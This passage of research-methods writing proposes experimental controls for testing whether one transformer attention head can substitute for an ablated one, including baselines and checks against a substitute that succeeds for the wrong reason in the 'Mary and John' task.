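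A fair test of the similarity measures should also compare attention patterns with and without the sink, outputs after the output projection with their averages removed, and weights in a way that ignores internal coordinates. It should check how well each measure predicts both scores averaged over many texts and scores on single texts, since the best substitute may differ from text to text.

Experiments should compare each substitute with three controls, namely the missing head's average output, a random vector of similar length and a randomly chosen head, fitting the factors in the same way for all four. If the missing head has backups, a second run that holds them at their original outputs would show how much of the head's original function the substitute can supply by itself.

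A substitute might also succeed for the wrong reason. In the "Mary and John" task, a head that always promotes "Mary" would restore the right answer on one sentence without finding the name in the text. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes controls for a related experiment, which moves a head's activation from one prompt into another that requires a different operation. One control takes the activation from a prompt that requires the same operation, another takes it from a prompt with the same answer, and a third makes a random change of matching size instead. Similar controls for substitution would help distinguish a head that does the missing head's job from one that happens to promote the same word.
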